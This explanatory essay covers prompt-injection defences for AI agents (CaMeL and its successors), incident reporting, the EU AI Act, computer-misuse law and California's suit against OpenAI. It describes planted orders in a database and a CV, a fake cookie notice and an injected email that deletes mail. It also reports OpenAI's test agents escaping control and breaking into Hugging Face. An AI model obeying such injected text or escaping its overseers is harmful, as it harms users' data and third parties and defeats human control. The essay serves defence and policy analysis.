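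Part of the difference may come from the models, since writing a complete program in advance is hard. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested an extended version of CaMeL with five models and found that the loss of usefulness tended to shrink as the models got better. The policies matter too, since Garby and colleagues report that switching them on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. If a developer switches them off, the agent is more useful and still can't follow a stranger's instructions, but it can send Bob's message to the wrong address.

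CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence.

CaMeL's score of zero is better evidence of security than the tool filter's. The filter leaves the agent with whatever tools the user's task requires, so if the task involves sending mail, an injected instruction can use the mail tool too. In CaMeL, the program already exists when the system processes a stranger's email, so nothing in the email can add a step to it. A new attack could easily change the filter's score, but it could break CaMeL's control flow only by exploiting a flaw in the design or the code.

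Garby and colleagues found faults in how CaMeL tracks secrets. Suppose a program sets a marker to "rich" and clears it if the bank balance is below some limit. CaMeL labels a variable as secret only when a step that depends on the secret changes it. If the balance is high, the program skips the clearing step, so the marker keeps its public label. If the program then sends an email only when the marker is still there, the email reveals that the balance is high. An outsider can't write such a program for CaMeL, so the leak can happen only if the privileged model writes one. Garby and colleagues built a replacement and used a computer-checked proof to show that its tracking is sound. In the banking tests, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policies.

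### Where a fixed plan is not enough

A user might tell the assistant, "Do whatever Anna asks in her email". CaMeL can't write the program for this request in advance, because the steps are in text that the privileged model isn't allowed to read. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo, shows that defences generally handle this kind of work poorly. Five defences that had done well on AgentDojo completed far fewer tasks on AgentDyn.

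Agents that operate a screen pose a similar difficulty because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for everything it expected might appear. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

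An attacker could still steer an agent down the wrong branch of its plan. A plan for visiting a website usually includes a step for closing the cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site without taking any action outside its plan. Policies are little help here because "click at this point" could mean almost anything, unlike "send email", which is clear enough for a policy to check.

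CaMeL's protection also fails to carry over when agents work together, even if each of them runs it. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a co-worker. One agent read the database, where the researchers had planted an order to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent correctly treated this text as data and put it in a summary, which it then included in a request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as an instruction from its user, so its privileged model read the planted order and added a step that emailed the data out.

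Their remedy gives each agent two separate channels, one for instructions and one for outside data. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL alone, and never with the two channels. The last improvement is small, but it closes a route that an attacker could learn to use every time. The mail assistant, which its maker had split into a reading agent and a sending agent, would need the same two channels.

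Nikolaou and colleagues added a check that runs before the program does. It maps every order in which the program's steps could occur, then tests the map against rules such as "nobody isolates a computer from the network without approval". If a sequence breaks a rule, the check returns that sequence to the privileged model, which tries to write a better program. Because the check simplifies loops, it will sometimes reject a safe program. But unlike CaMeL's separation of data, such rules can prevent accidents. For example, "no permanent deletion without confirmation" would apply to the program that came from the user's own vague order.

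### Decisions that depend on the attacker's goal

The maker can build any of these defences without knowing what an attacker wants, but needs some idea of it to decide which to build first. A minimal cut set doesn't show which of its repairs is more urgent. A law firm whose files would interest a rival should build a hold on outgoing mail before a bin for deleted messages. A campaign group whose opponents want to silence it might build the bin first.

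Knowing how attackers usually work also helps defenders set priorities. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites studies showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheap and reliable methods, such as stealing passwords, to sophisticated attacks on a model. A maker who spent the whole budget on CaMeL and left the user's account with a weak password would still be exposed to the more likely attack. The paper nevertheless recommends preparing for the rarer attacks because the harm could be large.

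The attacker's goal matters again after an attack, because a thief who failed to get the contract may try again, perhaps by telephone, whereas after an accident nobody will be looking for another way in.

### What to record when nobody knows the intent

After the deletion, the user at first knows only that the mail is gone, so a report form that begins with "type of attack" forces them to guess. A better form would let them leave uncertain fields open.

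| Field | Entry on the first morning |
|---|---|
| Effect | 4,000 messages permanently deleted |
| Sequence of events | The assistant read the inbox, then called the delete tool once |
| Authority used | The user's |
| Weakness | The tool deletes in bulk without confirmation |
| Threat source | Unknown |
| Attacker's goal, if any | Unknown |
| Evidence kept | Everything the model read before the call, and the call itself |

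The first four entries are enough to justify a repair. The last makes it possible to fill in the other two later, because a hidden order in the text the model read would point to an attacker. The maker has to keep that text where the assistant can't reach it. Otherwise, the stranger's email could also have contained an order for the assistant to delete the email.

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to make a three-part list of what a security report about an agent should contain. They start from the premise that an incident with an ordinary AI system may involve only one input and one output, while an agent goes through a long series of steps.

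- *The agent and its course of action*: all messages, the model's written reasoning, the origin of outside data, everything the agent read or changed, and its autonomy.
- *Its abilities*: trust boundaries, tools, actions on the operating system, the identity under which it acted, the access tokens it used, and the chain of people and agents that passed the task on.
- *Its parts*: the agents involved, the protocols that connected them, and the messages they exchanged.

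Several items come in pairs, one for what the design allowed and one for what happened. A mail assistant may have had permission to use twelve tools but used only two. Its design may require a person's approval for deletions, but the user may have switched that off. An investigator who had only the design documents would then try to work out how the attack bypassed an approval step that was switched off.

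The chain of delegation matters because the person who started a task may not have caused the incident. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the cause could also be the data, a malicious agent or tool, faulty communication between agents, or a mistake in setting up the system. Only some of these causes involve an attacker, and the same records help to tell them apart. However, the items on the list describe the agent system, not the attacker's goal or the resulting harm. A complete report would have to add both, though the goal could be recorded as "unknown".

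Keeping so much information also creates risks. A mail assistant's logs, for example, contain the user's mail. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that somebody could attack a company just to force it to file a report that discloses its secrets, and they distinguish the evidence a company should keep from the part it should disclose. They suggest that standard reports replace free text with fixed categories, each broad enough to cover a reasonable number of incidents. They also cite European aviation, where the law makes reporting compulsory, requires identities to be removed, and protects the people who report from punishment. That seems a good model for accidents with agents, since an employee who gave an agent a vague order has an obvious reason not to report the accident.

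The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues note that actual harm triggers this duty, not a compromise of the system alone. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's assistant, which nobody is known to have used against a customer, would not have triggered it. Anyone who wants to learn from such near misses has to look in CVE records or companies' own disclosures.

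### Errors and attacks in the EU AI Act

The AI Act deals with accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs of Article 15. Under paragraph 4, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" that arise within the system or its surroundings, including from its interaction with people. Suggested measures include backup plans. Under paragraph 5, the same systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

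A mail assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but software that scores job applicants does. If a candidate's CV has two columns and the system reads them in the wrong order, paragraph 4 applies. If a candidate hides an instruction in the CV for the model to approve it, paragraph 5 seems to apply even though the candidate was entitled to send a CV, because "unauthorised" presumably refers to changing the score.

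These duties apply before anything goes wrong, so a provider can't delay meeting them because an attacker's intentions are unknown. A provider has to prepare for both badly formatted and dishonest CVs. One measure, such as having a person check surprising scores, may work for both.

Paragraph 5's list of things to defend against contains a familiar mix of attacks, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, and weaknesses, such as "model flaws". An agent that breaks rules on its own initiative is harder to classify. Its behaviour may look like an attack, but the agent isn't a third party, so it fits better under paragraph 4, which covers faults within the system.

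Neither paragraph applies yet. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, amendments have postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The duty to report serious incidents has applied since 2 August 2026. The logging requirements are in the same postponed chapter as Article 15, so a provider may have to report an incident before it has to keep the records that would explain it.

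When the logging duties apply, companies will have to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this may be too short if an attacker plants something in an agent's memory gradually. The Act also doesn't specify that the logs must cover tool calls, changes to memory or delegation.

### Authorization and intent in computer-misuse law

Criminal law deals with a person's conduct, so it can't ignore intent the way an engineer repairing the delete tool can. The main American computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation or beyond what they are authorised to access. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that the person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised.

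Both conditions, lack of authorization and intent, are needed because the technical steps can be identical. An administrator and an attacker may type the same command to copy the same file, and only authorization distinguishes them. An attacker and a visitor who follows a broken link may both reach a private page, but only the attacker meant to get there.

The stranger who wrote to the mail assistant is hard to fit into this scheme. Anyone may send an email, the stranger never logged in to anything, and the program that deleted the mail had the user's full authority. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Calo, Evtimov and colleagues argued that the law had developed around breaking into computers, while the new techniques manipulate a system that is working normally. One of their examples is the altered stop sign. They warned that if the law didn't adjust, some harmful acts might go unpunished,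 companies might have too little reason to secure their systems, and researchers might be afraid to test them.

Another part of the American statute may apply better to the stranger. It covers anyone who knowingly transmits "information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorization. A hidden instruction that destroys four thousand messages seems to fit. The theft of the contract is harder to prosecute because it damages nothing, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the thief gained access to the files through the assistant.

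The US Supreme Court narrowed what counts as exceeding authorized access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had used a valid account to look up a number plate in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorized access, because he was entitled to use that part of the database, whatever his reason for the search. A bad motive therefore doesn't turn permitted access into a crime under that provision, so the thief's wish to sell the contract would not decide the case involving the assistant. That case would depend on whether the thief had any right to reach the files. The thief surely had none, but a court would still have to decide whether sending an email amounts to access.

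The third danger has become somewhat smaller. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy also depends on intent, since a researcher and a thief might send the same test message, and it doesn't prevent a company from suing.

These laws assume a human attacker with a goal. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no person had told them to, and it would be hard to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the access.

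### California's suit against OpenAI

California's civil case, filed on 16 November 2026, avoids this difficulty because neither of the laws it relies on requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. These are the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights the public shares. A few days earlier, four nonprofits had sued OpenAI and four other AI companies under the same competition law (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

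The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". California argues that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed protections from them for its experiments, and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws and poor oversight. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring.

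This argument is about weaknesses, and it holds whether the agents were adversaries or faulty tools. If OpenAI could foresee that its agents might break out, it had reason to contain them. The state still has to prove what the company knew and when. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Incidents before July would help show that the company had warning, while later ones would be more relevant to whether it has fixed the problem.

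California wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. The orders are probably a more serious threat to OpenAI than the penalties. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though they could be far larger if the court counted every customer the company had misled.

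OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also quotes Pusateri as saying that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. OpenAI has said that the incident did not affect its customers' data. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five of its own customers' datasets.

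The claim that every laboratory faces the same challenge could help OpenAI if it shows that its safeguards were as good as anyone's at the time. The claim could also help California, because a danger the whole industry has identified is hard to call unforeseeable.
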